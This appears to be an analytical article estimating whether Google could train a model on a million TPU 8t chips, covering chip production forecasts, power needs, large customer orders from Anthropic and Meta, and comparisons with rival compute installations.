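Google's executives have talked about TPU 8t as if customers could already get it. In July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, named it among the accelerators Google offers. In October, Kurian praised its price and performance, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Some customers may have early access, but neither executive gave a chip count.

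Pichai, Google's chief executive, also said that Virgo lets customers connect "a million AI accelerators across multiple data center sits". The term "AI accelerators" includes Nvidia's GPUs as well as TPUs, and the statement describes what the network allows. On the same call, he said that Google had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4. That run is the most likely to approach the size of a full fabric, but Pichai did not say which chips it used, or how many.

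Google's later statements add little. In its SEMICON Taiwan talk in September, Google described the same design as in the April posts, according to Lin's report.

The two systems that Google added in November are mainly for inference. Tom's Hardware reports that TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as TPU 8t but connects its chips in the Boardfly layout instead of a torus. It is meant for confidential inference, and Google also recommends it for small-scale training. Dotson (2026) explains in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips in one package to give models more working memory for long documents. Neither system adds to a cluster of TPU 8t superpods. If anything, TPU 8tx uses silicon that could have gone into those superpods, and a future count of TPU 8t chips made could include some that Google never intended for large training runs.

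Customers have reported much smaller systems. Google Cloud says on its product page that Lightricks, a company that trains video models, achieved "linear scaling across thousands of TPU cores."

### How many TPUs has Google made?

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it makes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a way to estimate the number from Broadcom's accounts, since Broadcom supplies most of the chips. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025, and said that custom accelerators made up about 65% of such revenue. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of that to Google. Dividing that figure by the price per chip gives the estimate.

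Epoch AI's median price estimates are $4,100 for a chip from Trillium, the sixth generation, and $12,000 for an Ironwood chip. If Google had bought only Ironwood in 2025, $12 billion would have bought a million chips. Most of the chips were older and cheaper, so Google probably bought well over a million that year.

Forecasts for 2026 are higher still. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) gives 4.3 million TPUs, and Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* gives about 4 million, up from an earlier forecast of 2 million. But for 2028, The Next Web expects more than 35 million and Peddie expects 7 million, so the forecasts are a poor guide to later supply.

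These totals cover every type of TPU, and neither source gives a figure for TPU 8t alone. According to Epoch AI, Google has usually started producing earlier generations before or around the time it opened them to selected customers, and reached full production by general release. So TPU 8t production has probably begun. But Ironwood only entered production in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI places its large-scale ramp in 2026, the year after Google announced it. If TPU 8t follows the same schedule, most TPU 8t chips will arrive in 2027, and most of the 4 million TPUs made in 2026 will be older types.

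Finished chips also can't run until buildings, power and network connections are ready. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes that chips are first used three months after they are sold. On that assumption, about a fifth of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running.

Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. The Next Web reports that 400,000 Ironwood chips in finished racks cost an estimated $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. If TPU 8t costs about the same per chip, as Google's performance-per-dollar figures suggest, a million chips would cost about $25 billion. In the spring, Google planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on infrastructure in 2026, about 60% of it on servers. A million-chip cluster would take just under a quarter of that server budget.

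### How much power would a million chips need?

Google's April posts give no power figure for TPU 8t, so the table uses the two estimates from the earlier comparison with Nvidia. One is 1 kilowatt per chip, based on Anthropic's order for Ironwood, and the other is 1.4 kilowatts, based on Google's claims about TPU 8t. The lower figure is probably too low even for Ironwood, because Techzine's *Google launches long awaited Ironwood TPU for AI inferencing* describes the order as "up to" a million chips and "more than" a gigawatt.

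The last row adds the spare hardware that a job would need if TPU 8t's blocks broke down as often as Ironwood's.

| System | Chips | Power at 1 kW per chip | Power at 1.4 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One superpod | 9,600 | 10 MW | 13 MW |
| One Virgo fabric | 134,400 | 134 MW | 188 MW |
| A million chips | 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | 1,400 MW |
| A million working chips, with spares | about 1,114,000 | 1,110 MW | 1,560 MW |

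It isn't clear whether Anthropic's gigawatt includes cooling. If it covers only the computing equipment, and cooling and other losses add 10%, for example, the highest figure in the table rises to about 1.7 gigawatts.

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total for research, training and its products at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is enough to supply about 1.5 million average American homes. A million TPU 8t chips would need between half and three-quarters as much for a single job.

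The number of sites a million-chip cluster needs depends on how much power each site has. Google's posts about TPU 8t do not give the capacity of any site. Epoch AI imagined a network of 23 sites, averaging about 430 megawatts each, for a 10-gigawatt training run. A site of that size could hold two or three Virgo fabrics, so a million chips would need three or four sites.

A single campus with 1.6 gigawatts could therefore hold all eight fabrics of a million-chip cluster in neighbouring buildings, where signals take microseconds to travel between fabrics. That would avoid most of the problems with long-distance training. But Google says it uses several sites because it cannot get enough power at one.

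### What do the Anthropic and Meta orders cover?

The largest TPU orders are big enough to fill several clusters of a million chips each. Tom's Hardware reported in April that a gigawatt of TPU capacity for Anthropic was coming online during 2026, and that a regulatory filing of 6 April confirmed another 3.5 gigawatts starting in 2027. At 1 to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the 3.5 gigawatts alone would power 2.5 million to 3.5 million chips.

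The 3.5-gigawatt order starts in 2027, but the report gives no end date and does not name the type of TPU or the sites. The order for a million chips in 2026 is more specific, but it doesn't describe a single cluster either. Patel and colleagues expected Anthropic to buy the first 400,000 chips outright, all of them Ironwood, the generation before TPU 8t. Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 from Google's cloud, so the million chips would be split between at least two groups of data centres with different operators.

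Anthropic also needs much of this capacity to serve its customers. Epoch AI links the company's search for more computing power to rapidly growing demand for its models. At 8-bit precision, a million Ironwood chips have the same peak speed as about 2.3 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s from all its suppliers at the end of 2025, so the order would roughly triple its capacity.

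Meta's order is less certain. In April, Tom's Hardware described a multi-year rental agreement that might involve 500,000 to 800,000 TPUs by 2027 if the first tests went well. That range is an estimate, and even its upper end is below a million. By November, Tom's Hardware counted Meta among the customers that had moved to TPUs, but did not say how many chips Meta was using.

Apple's agreement is a clearer case of capacity unrelated to large training runs. Apple sends requests for its Siri assistant to Gemini models on Google's TPUs, in a deal worth about $1 billion a year. Many small groups of chips can answer such requests without exchanging data with each other.

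Haranas reports that Google has more than 100 significant TPU customers and supplies some of them with complete TPU systems for their own data centres. Google has also agreed to offer TPUs through Oracle and Crux AI, an infrastructure company. These deals increase the total number of TPUs, but Google can't use the chips in customers' data centres for its own training runs.

### How much of a lab's capacity goes into one run?

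Figures for OpenAI give the best idea of how a large AI company divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI has found a similar pattern at other labs.

If Anthropic divided a million TPUs in the same way, about 500,000 would run models for customers, and on average fewer than 250,000 would be training a final model. This is only an illustration, since it combines OpenAI's figures from two different years. A company could also use more of its chips to train a final model for a few weeks, but that would leave fewer for customers and other research.

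Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in TPUs. But its best guess is that Google DeepMind, which trains Gemini, used slightly less than half of that capacity. The rest went to cloud customers and other Google products.

Google was also short of computing capacity in 2026. Pichai said in July that the company was still "supply constrained", and Epoch AI reported in September that it was among the companies renting capacity from SpaceX, a competitor. Google is therefore unlikely to have a million of its newest chips free for a single job. Reserving that many would also mean turning away paying customers during the run.

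### How large are the rival installations?

Amazon came close to a million chips before Google announced TPU 8t. Its Project Rainier data centres, built for Anthropic, use Amazon's own Trainium2 accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 there were about 714,000 chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, and about 320,000 at Madison, Mississippi, for a total of just over a million.

The site estimates are rough. Epoch AI's 90% range is 500,000 to a million chips for New Carlisle and 190,000 to 540,000 for Madison. Amazon confirmed nearly 500,000 chips at New Carlisle by October 2025 and planned a million by the end of that year. Epoch AI also used its site estimates to estimate Amazon's total stock of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, but Amazon later reported 1.4 million.

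A Trainium2 is also much slower than a TPU 8t. Epoch AI counts about 1.5 Trainium2s as equal to one H100. If TPU 8t runs 8-bit calculations at half its 4-bit speed, it is equal to about 3.2 H100s, or nearly five Trainium2s. New Carlisle's 714,000 chips would then have about the same peak speed as 150,000 TPU 8t chips, slightly more than one Virgo fabric connects.

The table converts Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 in the same way. Every row except the last gives the total for a whole company or lab, so none of that company's or lab's sites could have been larger than that total.

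| Company or site | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | TPU 8t chips with the same peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 550,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 500,000 |
| Anthropic (all suppliers) | 1,190,000 | 370,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 310,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 190,000 |
| Amazon's New Carlisle site | about 480,000 | 150,000 |

A million TPU 8t chips would provide as much computing power as about 3.2 million H100s. That is almost as much as OpenAI and Google DeepMind together used at the end of 2025, and about as much as Google's entire stock, if DeepMind's share was slightly under half. The DeepMind estimate is particularly uncertain, ranging from 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, but even the top of that range is below 3.2 million.

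Most of these companies have grown quickly since then. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. It rents its capacity from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, so its chips are divided between the data centres of at least five companies. The table's figure for SpaceX, 615,000 H100 equivalents, covers everything its AI division used in December 2025, and its Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee may have passed that figure alone by now. But SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so no one company can use all of SpaceX's chips for a training run.

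None of these counts shows how many chips work together. Epoch AI bases its site estimates on satellite data and owners' statements, which can show that a building exists and roughly how many chips it holds, but not whether one network connects all the chips or whether any job has ever used them all. Published figures for single jobs are far smaller. Meta's test of recovery from failures used 98,000 GPUs in four buildings, about a seventh of Epoch AI's chip estimate for New Carlisle.
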